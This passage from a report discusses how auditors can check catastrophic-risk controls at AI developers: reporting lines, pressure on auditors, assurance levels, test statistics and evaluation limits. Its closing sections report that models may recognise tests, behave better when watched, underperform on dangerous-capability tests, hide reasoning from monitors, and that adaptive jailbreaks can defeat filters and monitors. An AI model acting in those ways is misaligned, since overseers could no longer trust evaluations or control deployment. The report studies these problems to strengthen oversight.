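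| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who gets the full report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | The company | Executives | Executives, who may pass it on | The auditor depends on the people she checks |
| A board committee | The company | The committee | Directors | Directors may accept risks the public would not |
| The evaluator volunteers | Donors | The evaluator, or the company by withdrawing access | Whoever the access agreement names | The company can refuse to cooperate |
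| A regulator | The company, through a fee | The regulator | The regulator and directors | It needs a law and expert officials |

If the aim is only to inform directors, a board committee that hires the auditor itself may be enough. Assurance for the public requires a regulator or another body that the developer can't dismiss. A public summary is useful, but it can't contain everything, so the public needs someone acting on its behalf to read the full report.

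Someone also has to check the auditors. The paper proposes a body like the one that inspects the auditors of US listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### How bank supervisors use internal audit

Banks have both internal auditors and outside supervisors. US bank examiners can read a bank's internal audit reports and the working papers behind them. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, says supervisors should talk regularly with a bank's internal auditors about risks and how management is fixing weaknesses.

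Bank examiners first assess whether a bank's internal auditors do good work. If they do, the examiners can rely on some of that work and spend more time elsewhere. This gives the bank a reason to employ good auditors, because bad ones lead to more questions from the government. Most of what examiners learn stays confidential, so a bank can be frank with them about a weakness without revealing it to thieves.

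An AI regulator with the same powers could read the finding about three missing sign-offs, see that the fix was overdue and ask the directors why. If her board ignored her, the chief audit executive would no longer have to choose between giving up and becoming a whistleblower. But if they knew a regulator would read the reports, auditors might soften them, or executives might ask auditors to deliver bad news only by phone.

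None of the American state laws on frontier AI gives a regulator routine access to internal audit reports. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. British financial regulators can go further and appoint an outside expert to examine a firm at the firm's expense.

Reading reports is only useful if the regulator acts on them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023.

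### Secrecy, access and small evaluators

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Most third parties are not auditors, but each additional person who can see a developer's security plans gives a foreign state someone else to bribe or hack. Auditors can reduce the risk by reading documents on company premises, using monitored computers and dividing the most sensitive material among several people. Banks and defence contractors already admit outside reviewers under such conditions.

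Companies usually protect secrets by showing the auditor less, which weakens her conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what she couldn't see, as financial auditors sometimes do. At the very least, she should list each refusal in her report to the board.

The shortage of evaluators will take longer to fix. METR and similar groups are small, and most have never done a formal compliance review. Auditors may also refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits that could bankrupt them. The paper suggests training academic researchers as auditors and giving careful auditors limited legal protection. If governments require audits faster than the profession can grow, developers will get reports from people who may not know what to look for.

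### Combining inside and outside checks

Homewood and colleagues think internal and outside reviews complement each other. Auditors call coordinating these reviews "combined assurance", a term that South Africa's King code on corporate governance popularised from 2009. It gives the board a single account, usually prepared by the chief audit executive, of which controls have been checked, how thoroughly and with what result.

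For the release gate, part of that account might look like this:

| Question | Internal audit | Outside evaluator | What directors can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the executive sign before each launch? | Checked all nine releases and found two late signatures | Did not look | The control failed twice |
| Would the hacking test reveal a dangerous ability? | Lacked the expertise to judge | Ran a longer test on one model and found abilities the company had missed | The test is too weak for at least that model |
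| Did customers get the model that the company tested? | Compared the files for all nine releases | Accepted the company's word | One good check, although two reports mention it |
| Could former contractors copy the weights? | Plans to look next year | Outside the contract | No assurance |

Directors who received the two reports separately might not notice that nobody had checked the contractors' access. They might also count the third question as settled twice.

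The author of a single account can hide a disagreement. If the outside evaluator says the hacking test is worthless and the internal auditor thinks it needs minor changes, a summary such as "some improvements recommended" would satisfy neither of them and mislead the board. The account should give both opinions and attach the evaluator's full report. The committee should also meet the evaluator without the chief audit executive and ask whether the table is fair.

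## Whether reporting lines protect auditors from executives

A private meeting between directors and an auditor is useful only if she says what she thinks. A chief audit executive who reports directly to the board may still soften a finding because she fears the chief executive or hopes he will promote her. Researchers have studied this problem in ordinary companies, mostly with accounting examples. None of the studies covered catastrophic risk controls, so applying their findings to an AI developer takes some guesswork.

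### A direct line is common, and so is pressure

Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). Nearly 55% said they had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told to stay out of a high-risk area, according to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). An AI developer's board should worry most about the second kind of order, because if an executive keeps the bioweapons filter out of the audit plan, the audit will produce no findings about it.

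Some pressure was harder to prove. In slides about the research, Miller describes an audit head who took an issue to the board against an executive's wishes and then stopped getting invitations to key executive meetings. In another case, an executive gave the chief executive and the board his version of events before the auditor could present hers. Other auditors lost access to information, or lost their jobs in what was described as a restructuring.

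A functional reporting line doesn't stop executives from leaving auditors out of meetings. This would matter more at an AI developer than at most companies, because executives might decide on a release over a weekend in a chat channel that the auditor can't see.

Auditors with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond to the survey, and "at least once" could cover a whole career. An order to change a finding also doesn't always work. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) describes an IT director at a large American retailer who wanted key findings deleted from a report. The audit head said the quality of her team's evidence helped resolve the dispute and get the findings reported.

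A larger survey the same year, covering 14,518 internal auditors of all ranks in 166 countries, gave lower figures. According to the finance magazine CFO, 23% had been ordered to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid. Another 11% preferred not to answer. Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures* reports that 29% of audit heads described such pressure, compared with 20% of junior staff. But 14% of the junior staff declined to answer, against 5% of the heads, so the true gap may be smaller.

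Most of these audit heads already had a direct line to directors. According to *Ethics and Pressure*, Rittenberg's report on the larger survey, 72% reported functionally to an audit committee or board, and 80% did in North America. Yet management formally evaluated the performance of 61% of the North American heads. One audit executive in Zimbabwe told Rittenberg that management usually writes the evaluation and the committee usually accepts it.

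These figures show that a formal direct line doesn't guarantee protection from pressure, but not whether auditors who have one face less pressure than those who don't. Interviews for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* suggested that a strong relationship with the audit committee's chair was a key protection. It failed where the committee didn't want bad news, or where the chair or chief executive dominated the committee. However, *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009) found that a strong relationship with the committee did not seem to make auditors more willing to report a breakdown in risk procedures.

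### When the audit committee is the audience

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which experienced internal auditors rated the risk of fraud at an invented company. Half would report to the audit committee and half to management. If reporting directly to the committee makes auditors braver, the first group should have given higher ratings.

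Auditors gave lower risk ratings when they reported to the committee, and they felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to it. The paper gives the number of auditors as 172, but a Japanese review of 11 experiments, *内部監査人の独立性・客観性に関する実験研究と測定尺度の再検討* (Yushita [湯下], 2026), gives it as 142, from 21 organisations.

One possible reason is that a high rating sent to a manager can work as a quiet warning, while the same rating sent to directors may start an investigation into people the auditor works with. Auditors at an AI developer might be even more afraid to give a high rating, because it could delay a launch worth billions of dollars. But a weak hacking test may be an innocent mistake, which is probably easier to report to directors than fraud, because fraud implies that somebody is dishonest.

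A later experiment gave a different answer. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Internal Audit Report Type and Reporting Relationship*, Boyle (2012) varied whether the chief audit executive reported mainly to management or to the audit committee's chair. He also varied what the internal auditors told the public: nothing, a description of their work, assurance on the company's controls, or both. Each participant, a practising auditor, saw one of the eight combinations.

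Auditors rated control risk higher when the chief audit executive reported to the committee's chair. The effect on fraud risk ratings was only marginally significant. Auditors did rate fraud risk higher when the public would receive assurance on the controls, but not when it would receive only a description of the auditors' work. Boyle later published an article on the same question with DeZoort and Hermanson (2015).

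Both experiments could be right. Boyle's clearest result for the direct line concerned controls, while Norman and her colleagues asked only about fraud. Perhaps a direct line helps an auditor criticise a process but not a person. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (Gramling and Schneider, 2018) offers some support for this. In its experiment, internal auditors were less likely to call a problem a "material weakness", the most serious grade, if it concerned top management's attitude than if it concerned a specific process.

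An auditor might readily report that a deployment tool doesn't check for sign-offs, but hesitate to report that the chief executive tells people to ignore sign-offs. The second finding is much more important. The committee should ask about it directly, because the auditor may not raise it.

Higher ratings aren't always better, since an auditor who rated every risk high wouldn't help directors tell which risks are most serious. Directors can rely less on ratings by asking for the facts behind them, because a finding such as "three of 40 deployments had no sign-off" is harder to soften than a rating of "high". They can also ask for the auditor's first rating and the reason for any change.

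### Auditors who hope for promotion

Some companies move promising employees through internal audit for a few years before making them managers, which researchers call using the function as a management training ground. An AI developer could accidentally create a similar arrangement if it borrowed engineers from research to audit capability tests. An engineer who wants to return to research in a year has a good reason to avoid displeasing the head of research.

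Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised?*, gave 74 internal auditors a case in which management wanted to record revenue aggressively. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely than the others to side with management.

Some participants also had a more powerful board, with more control over promotions into management. This made the auditors less objective, which counts against giving directors control over auditors' careers. But the experiment didn't test the power to decide whether the chief audit executive keeps her job, which is different from the power to choose senior managers.

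Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) combined the two questions in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground and Reporting Lines*. They gave 79 internal auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment.

The reporting line made no significant difference to the auditors' risk ratings unless internal audit was a training ground for management jobs. In that case, auditors who reported to management gave ratings closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the audit committee. A direct line to the committee therefore helped protect the auditors who had the most to gain from pleasing executives.

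The auditors' final recommendations were less reassuring. Auditors whose department served as a training ground for future managers were more supportive of the investment, which management favoured. Auditors who reported to the committee also recommended it more strongly than those who reported to management, which the researchers hadn't expected.

Not every study has found that auditors' career paths affect their judgements. *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020), a dissertation, compared career auditors with auditors on their way to management jobs, using participants from the US and India. Some reported to the audit committee chair and others to the chief financial officer. The two kinds of auditor made similar judgements under either reporting line.

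The evidence is mixed, but a developer could reduce the risk without much difficulty. It could bar borrowed engineers from returning to a team they had audited for, say, two years. A permanent ban would deter the few people with the right skills. The rule should also cover other teams under the same executive, or an engineer could audit the cyber team leniently and be rewarded with a job on the model training team.

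### How auditors come to serve executives

An auditor can lose her independence without being frightened or ambitious. Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit, and cites interview and field research on the problem. Roussy (2013) interviewed internal auditors in Quebec's public sector and concluded that they acted mainly as helpers and protectors of the top manager, rather than as watchdogs for the audit committee. In a field study, Guénin-Paracini, Malsch and Tremblay (2015) stressed how much auditors depend on the cooperation of the people they audit.

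Such an auditor may sincerely believe that part of her job is to spare her boss embarrassment, so she fixes problems quietly and tells the directors little. Public bodies often have weaker audit committees than large companies, so Roussy's auditors may have had less support than most. But auditors at AI developers face a temptation that those in a provincial ministry don't. An auditor who believes her company is more careful than its rivals may come to see helping it win as a safety measure.

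Hiring an outside firm to do the internal audit may not solve this. Yushita describes an experiment by Ahlawat and Lowe (2004) with 66 auditors, 35 from inside companies and 31 from large accounting firms. Each played the internal auditor of either the buyer or the seller in a company sale, and judged how much of the seller's inventory was obsolete. Their answers depended heavily on which side they were on, and much less on whether they were employees or outsiders.

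An auditor can also become part of management by taking on other duties. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise* surveyed more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals in late 2025 and found that 32% worked in organisations where the head of internal audit also had second-line duties. Only 20% of respondents thought any shared duties threatened the auditors' independence.

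The report takes this to mean that the threat is limited in practice. I am reluctant to accept that because the respondents were describing their own departments, though some of their written comments are frank. Some respondents said their audit heads reported to management both functionally and administratively. A young AI company with only one person who understands risk may be especially tempted to make that person head of both risk and audit.

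### Independence is not enough

Even if a developer solves all these problems and hires an auditor who fears nobody, the auditor still has to notice when a hacking test is flawed.

In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, Abbott and colleagues (2016) studied internal auditors' independence using survey data from 189 chief internal auditors at Fortune 1000 companies, covering the 2009 financial year. They measured independence by comparing how much influence the audit committee and management each had over internal audit. They didn't rely on the formal reporting line because 96% of chief internal auditors in earlier research had said they reported to the audit committee, and a line that common may be ceremonial. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit work.

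The researchers then looked at signs of poor financial reporting, such as abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that a company's normal business doesn't explain. Internal audit improved reporting only where it was both independent and competent. Earlier researchers had added scores for the two qualities together, which assumes that more of one can make up for less of the other.

Some invented numbers show why adding them can mislead. Suppose a former bank auditor has a 10% chance of spotting the flaw in a hacking test and always reports what she finds. A borrowed engineer has an 80% chance of spotting it, but reports only half of what he finds. The directors' chance of hearing about the flaw is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a report:

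- Bank auditor: 0.10 × 1.00 = 10%
- Engineer: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The compromised engineer is more useful than the fearless auditor for this control, although the auditor would be much more useful for missing signatures, which almost anyone can find. If the two work together, and the engineer must write his test results in a shared file before any manager sees them, the directors' chance of learning about a failure could approach 80%.

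AI developers probably need both qualities too, though the study shows only that they were correlated with better reporting, not that they caused it. Its measure of competence would not carry over well, because AI engineers are expensive whether or not they know how to audit. A developer could spend a lot per hour on people with no audit experience.

### When auditors own shares

AI developers often pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest over several years. Auditors paid this way would lose money if their bad news lowered the share price, but they might lose more if they were dismissed before their shares vested.

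Suppose a chief audit executive has $3 million in unvested shares. Her report of a failure delays a launch and lowers the company's value by 5%, which costs her $150,000. If the chief executive then finds a reason to dismiss her, she could lose the whole $3 million. A ban on bonuses tied to launches wouldn't reduce either loss.

Staff at a private company often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so whoever decides who may take part in the sale has power over the auditor even after her shares have vested.

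The closest experimental evidence concerns bonuses rather than shares. In an experiment by DeZoort, Houston and Peters (2001), as Yushita describes it, 76 external auditors were asked how far they would rely on a client's internal auditors. The external auditors relied on the internal auditors less, and planned more hours of their own work, if the internal auditors could earn incentive pay. This happened for the subjective task of valuing inventory, but not for routine tests of controls.

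That experiment measured how much outsiders trusted the auditors, not whether incentive pay changed what the auditors did. The distinction is still useful, because owning shares can have little effect on an auditor's count of the signatures in a folder but could easily influence her view of whether a one-hour hacking test is long enough. Directors most need her judgement on questions like the length of that test.

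The simplest answer is to pay auditors a fixed amount in cash. This would be expensive, because engineers would want compensation for the shares they gave up. A cheaper option is a contract that lets the chief audit executive keep her unvested shares if the company dismisses her, unless the committee finds serious misconduct. That removes the threat of losing the $3 million but leaves her with an interest in the share price. Borrowed engineers may already own shares from earlier years. They should at least disclose these shares to the committee and leave the final rating to someone who owns none.

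### When a founder controls the company

A functional reporting line to the board can't protect an auditor much better than the board can protect itself. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Alphabet, so these founders can replace directors who side with an auditor against them.

Using internal audit as a training ground for managers might be harmless in family firms. Suh, Masli and Sweeney (2020), in *Do Management Training Grounds Reduce Internal Auditor Objectivity and External Auditor Reliance*, found that in non-family firms, but not in family firms, external auditors relied less on internal auditors from a training ground because they saw them as less objective. In a related experiment with 146 internal auditors in Mexico, working in a training ground again reduced objectivity only in non-family firms.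 The proposed explanation is that a controlling family's interests are aligned with the company's.

I doubt this applies to a founder-led AI developer. The Mexican auditors had to decide whether to support a doubtful forecast that would earn a bonus. A family that plans to own the company for generations has good reason to want an honest answer. At an AI developer, the founder may want the launch more than anyone, and much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company.

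Chief executives can have power over a board even without the voting control that some founders hold. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees and investors backed him, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board after he returned. An auditor who saw this would think carefully before asking directors to side with her against a popular chief executive.

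A founder-controlled company can make its directors harder to remove. Meta's privacy settlement requires a supermajority to remove a member of the privacy committee. A safety committee could have the same protection, but a founder is unlikely to offer it unless a regulator insists. Without that protection, the auditor needs a right to take serious findings to someone outside the company, since more private meetings with the same directors won't help much.

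### Which protections to choose

The evidence supports some protections better than others, and nobody has tested any of them at an AI developer.

| Protection | Evidence | What the developer's rules could say |
|---|---|---|
| Committee controls pay and dismissal | Surveys and interviews describe budget cuts and forced departures, but no experiment here isolates this protection | The committee writes the chief audit executive's evaluation and sets her pay; only the committee can dismiss her |
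| Private sessions | Interviews favour a close relationship with the chair; experiments disagree about whether a direct line makes auditors more candid | The committee meets her alone every quarter and asks what she left out and who objected |
| Limits on returning to audited teams | Two experiments found that hopes of promotion favour management; one found no difference | Borrowed engineers wait two years, unless the committee agrees to an earlier return |
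| Outside quality reviews | Auditors gave higher fraud ratings when the public would receive assurance, but this is only indirect support | The committee chooses a reviewer, who reports to it each year |

Control of the auditor's pay and dismissal should come first, even though the evidence is mostly from surveys and interviews. A private session with the committee is much less useful if the auditor knows that the chief executive will write her evaluation. The committee also has to do the evaluation itself, because executives still control her career if it signs whatever management drafts.

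Private sessions need some care because of what Norman and her colleagues found. If directors respond to each high rating by demanding to know who is to blame, the auditor will learn to give fewer high ratings. The chair could make bad news more routine by asking the auditor at every meeting, even in a quiet quarter, which finding worries her most.

The IIA's Standards require an outside review of an internal audit function at least every five years. That is too slow for an AI developer, which could release several generations of models in that time. Besides checking that the auditors follow their own manual, a useful reviewer would compare draft reports with final ones, list the audits that were dropped from the plan and interview auditors who had left.

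For example, she might find that the auditors changed 12 ratings in a year after hearing from management, and lowered 11 of them. Each change could have a good explanation, such as the auditors learning that an agent had no internet access. But if the evidence behind most of them hadn't changed, the committee would know that its direct reporting line wasn't protecting the auditors from management.

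## How much assurance anyone can give on catastrophic risk controls

Even an independent auditor can tell directors only what the evidence supports. Even with full access to the company, she probably can't show that its hacking tests would catch every dangerous model.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that accounting firms use in many countries. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on almost anything except past financial results, so a firm could use it to report on a release gate.

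To give reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. She then states an opinion, such as "In our opinion, the company complied with its safety framework." To give limited assurance, she does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. She says only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company broke its framework.

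These two statements mean different things, though a busy director could easily miss the difference. An auditor who hardly looked could also report that she noticed nothing. Under the IAASB standard, limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance, so directors need to ask what work the auditor did.

The standard also recognises that a wrong conclusion can sometimes do so much harm that only reasonable assurance is meaningful. A bioweapons filter seems like a clear example, but reasonable assurance on it may be impossible.

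Internal auditors follow the IIA's Standards instead. The IIA glossary says they may give limited or reasonable assurance, depending on the nature, timing and extent of their work, but it has no entry for either term. It also says an audit's overall conclusion should indicate whether performance was satisfactory. A committee that hears "satisfactory" should therefore ask which level of assurance the auditor means, and ideally the audit charter should define both levels.

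Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples, use judgement and rely on evidence that is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. An opinion on a process normally covers only the period the auditor examined, so a report that the release gate worked from January to December is not a prediction that it will work the following January.

### Design and operation

The auditor can give either level of assurance on a control's design or on its operation. For the release gate, directors might read one of these four statements:

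| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Design | "In our opinion, the gate would stop a model above the cyber threshold if staff followed the rules." | "Nothing we saw suggests that the gate would let through a model above the cyber threshold if staff followed the rules." |
| Operation | "In our opinion, staff followed the gate's rules for every release this year." | "Nothing we saw suggests that staff broke the gate's rules this year." |

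Directors would most like reasonable assurance on the design, but this is the hardest of the four to give.

The IAASB has a related standard for firms that process transactions for other companies. It explains that an opinion on design alone gives no assurance that a control achieved its purpose, because the auditor hasn't checked whether anyone used it. But if nobody will vouch for the design, the auditor usually can't conclude that the control was effective, only that it operated as described. An audit under the White House Accord could be limited to that conclusion.

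An auditor giving any of these opinions needs criteria clear enough that another auditor would reach a similar result. A promise that safeguards will be "adequate" is too vague, even for limited assurance, because the IAASB requires suitable criteria for limited as well as reasonable assurance. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. An auditor can test the claim that "the filter blocks at least 99% of these 12 kinds of request in English", and the wording makes clear that the claim doesn't cover other languages, such as French.

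### What the auditor can't conclude without access

Gomez and colleagues divide an auditor's evidence into four kinds, a classification they take from Homewood and colleagues. A company that withholds one kind removes particular conclusions from her report:

| Evidence | Examples | What she can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who was responsible for a decision, or whether the audit plan covers the right areas |
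| Procedural | Written procedures, system documents, test methods | Whether the company designed its controls well enough to carry out its policies |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether people follow the procedures in practice |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results, system settings | Whether a model's safeguards work; conclusions about the systems around it also become much weaker |

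Suppose the auditor of the release gate starts with only structural evidence. She can say that the company has a gate and that a named executive is responsible for it. She then gets the test procedures and learns that the hacking test lasts one hour. In an interview, an engineer tells her that the team reran a worrying test until the model passed. Finally, she gets technical access and finds that the digital fingerprint of the tested model doesn't match that of the released one. Each kind of evidence changed her opinion, and the company would have received the most favorable report if it had given her only the first.

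Structural evidence is the easiest to share, since much of it is already public or nearly so. Sharing technical evidence is the most dangerous, because a leak of the model weights could help cause a catastrophe. A company can reduce the risk by giving limited access. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models for a fixed period, with a limit on how much it could query.

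A reviewer can sometimes reach a conclusion from procedures alone, but only about the method. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model, METR reviewed how the company had tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous, and made recommendations without having the weights. The model could still be dangerous if staff applied a good method badly.

The auditor should also weigh where the evidence came from. Under the IAASB's general rule, evidence she obtains herself is more reliable than an answer to her question, and a record made at the time is more reliable than someone's memory. Two kinds of evidence that agree are usually stronger than either alone. If the sign-off folder matches the launch logs, she has better evidence than if two executives tell her the process works.

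### When the company refuses access

Gomez and colleagues say that if the company can't provide technical access even with safeguards, internal auditors should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. The IAASB is stricter. Once an auditor has agreed to give reasonable assurance, she can't switch to limited assurance just because she couldn't get the evidence. At either level, if a restriction keeps her from getting the evidence she needs, she has to qualify her conclusion, decline to give one or, in some cases, withdraw.

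The two positions are compatible if the auditor plans a limited engagement from the start and gets everything she needs for it. They conflict when a company refuses access halfway through. Under the looser approach, executives could withhold the logs and receive a reassuring "nothing has come to our attention" instead of an embarrassing "we can't say."

A committee should therefore put the stricter rule in its audit charter, even though internal auditors don't have to follow the IAASB. A director who reads "We could not reach a conclusion because the research team refused access to its logs" knows whom to call.

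### How quickly assurance goes out of date

A sound audit conclusion can become useless before the next audit. Gomez and colleagues rate the speed of this decay as high for models, medium for systems and low for governance. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The low rating for governance may be optimistic, because the paper notes that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025 and that such growth can create new teams that don't follow established processes. The paper also rates the speed of decay as low for audits that combine all three levels, because strong controls at one level can make up for decay at another. But directors won't learn from a recent review of the board's minutes that a new jailbreak has defeated the filter.

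According to figures the paper cites, major models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit of a capability test could therefore be three models out of date before the next audit. Threats can change just as fast. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

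| How often | What it offers | Where it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | The normal schedule for high-risk areas in other industries | Governance and stable systems | Findings can expire months before the next audit |
| Every three or six months | A shorter time in which a failure can go unnoticed | Models, fast-changing systems and fixes after an incident | Takes a lot of staff time |
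| When something happens | Limited assurance in six to eight weeks | New jailbreaks, incidents, skipped sign-offs | Disrupts teams that may already be handling a crisis |
| Continuously | Automatic checks that find problems almost at once | Logs, access rights and other things software can check | Expensive to build, and someone has to audit the software |

A six-to-eight-week review would use up about half of the 110 days between major models. Only continuous checks can keep up with every launch. For example, software could compare the fingerprints of the tested model and the one about to be released, and block the launch if they differed, but it couldn't judge whether the hacking test was any good.

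A mix of periodic and continuous checks is probably best. Auditors could review governance every year and retest the filters every quarter, while software could check launches and access rights continuously.

### What a clean test result can prove

Suppose an auditor sends 300 harmful requests to a misuse filter, and the filter blocks them all. A filter that misses 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 300, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05.

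If a control fails each trial with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were any higher, the control would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits the result, at 95% confidence |
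|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even the strongest result in the table may not be enough. If people sent a million harmful requests in a year, a filter that failed 0.01% of the time would let 100 through. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the requests are for, such as insults or help with a pathogen.

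A computer can send a filter 30,000 requests fairly cheaply. A skilled red team may need weeks for each attempt to steal the model's weights, so even 30 attempts would be a lot. Some controls offer very few trials of any kind. If an executive signed on time for all nine of a company's releases last year, the auditor can say with confidence that nobody missed a signature that year. But nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28% for the process itself.

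Software engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way.

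Doubts about the test itself can matter more than the measured failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim and that expert judgement will remain part of the case. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a filter fails less than 0.01% of the time. If she is wrong, it might fail every time. In the worst case, the chance of failure on the next request is then 5% × 100% plus 95% × 0.01%, or about 5%. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that she has misunderstood the filter, and another 30,000 trials of the same kind may do little to reduce that possibility.

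### When two controls fail together

Companies often reply that they don't rely on one control. If a filter misses a harmful request, a separate monitor may catch it. If each misses 1% of harmful requests and the failures are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past both.

But the failures may not be independent. The company might have trained the filter and the monitor on the same examples of attacks, so that a request in an unusual code gets past both. Suppose a tenth of each control's failures come from a cause that defeats the other as well:

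- Both fail from the shared cause: 10% of 1% = 0.1%
- Both fail separately: 0.9% × 0.9% = about 0.008%
- Total: about 0.11%

The two controls fail together about 11 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would imply. Adding a third control with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still defeat all three 0.1% of the time. A less accurate control built in a completely different way might be more useful.

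An auditor can look for shared causes of failure by asking who built each control, what data they used and which systems both controls depend on. She can also test the controls together. If she sent 3,000 attacks, she would expect about three to get past both controls in the shared-cause example, and probably none if the failures were independent. Separate teams often test each control on its own, which would not reveal this difference.

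### Attackers who adapt

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attempts the control will face in real use. An attacker can violate both assumptions by changing each request according to how the filter refused the last one.

If a filter fails at random 0.01% of the time, an attacker who learns nothing from refusals still has a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 30,000 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need far fewer. Once she finds a method that works, she can reuse it and post it online. The filter may then fail close to 100% of the time against that method until the company fixes the filter.

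A run of 30,000 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.01% only for requests like the ones tested, so it doesn't show what a determined attacker can do next month.

An auditor can partly deal with this by hiring skilled attackers and letting them adapt. "Four experts tried for 200 hours and did not get through" is a useful finding, especially if earlier teams succeeded in ten hours, but the auditor shouldn't treat it as a failure rate. She can also check whether the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account, since that limits how many tries an attacker gets. She should then test what happens when the attacker opens a new account.

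### Models that recognise tests

The model may also behave differently during a test. Developers reported in 2025 and 2026 that models sometimes write during an evaluation that it looks like a test. In a 2025 study of deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's models, OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence that the models misbehaved less when they thought they were being tested.

A model that behaves well only under observation, or that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, will look safer than it is. This is a more serious problem than ordinary measurement error, which can make a model look either safer or more dangerous.

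Suppose a model passes 300 trials, but in 120 of them it wrote that it suspected a test. If the auditor discards those, she has 180 trials left, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%. She should probably also discard any trials in which the model recognised the test without writing so, but she has no way to count them. If it recognised every test, she has no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

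Auditors can read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and this is still worth doing for now. But Anthropic reported in 2025 that its reasoning models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Training can also teach a model to hide what monitors look for, which is why METR questioned Anthropic about training pressure on Opus 4. As models become able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, a harmless-looking transcript becomes weaker evidence.

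An auditor should treat a model's written reasoning more like an interview than a system log. It can reveal a problem, but a lack of worrying statements doesn't prove there isn't one. The auditor can compare the reasoning with what the model did, build tests from real customer sessions so they look less artificial, and report how often the model mentioned a test.

### Is partial assurance worth having?

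One response is to give assurance where the evidence is good and accept weaker assurance elsewhere. Auditors can count missing sign-offs, find former contractors who still have access, and look for gaps in monitoring like the one before the Hugging Face attack. These checks don't require a theory of how models work internally. Fixing ordinary failures makes a catastrophe less likely, even if nobody can say by how much.

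The opposing view is that partial assurance can make a board's decisions worse. Suppose directors receive nine opinions giving reasonable assurance on signatures, passwords and logs, and one giving limited assurance on the model's behaviour. They may think the risk is almost fully covered. But if the model can help someone build a weapon and the filter doesn't work, the nine good opinions won't protect anyone. An executive who wants to launch the model could also cite the auditor to anyone who objects.

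This criticism is right about model behaviour, but it is a poor reason to stop auditing signatures and passwords. It would be better to report on model behaviour and these controls differently. The IAASB allows agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which a practitioner carries out specified tests and reports the facts without giving a conclusion. The report shouldn't use words such as "assurance" or "audit" in ways that could confuse readers.

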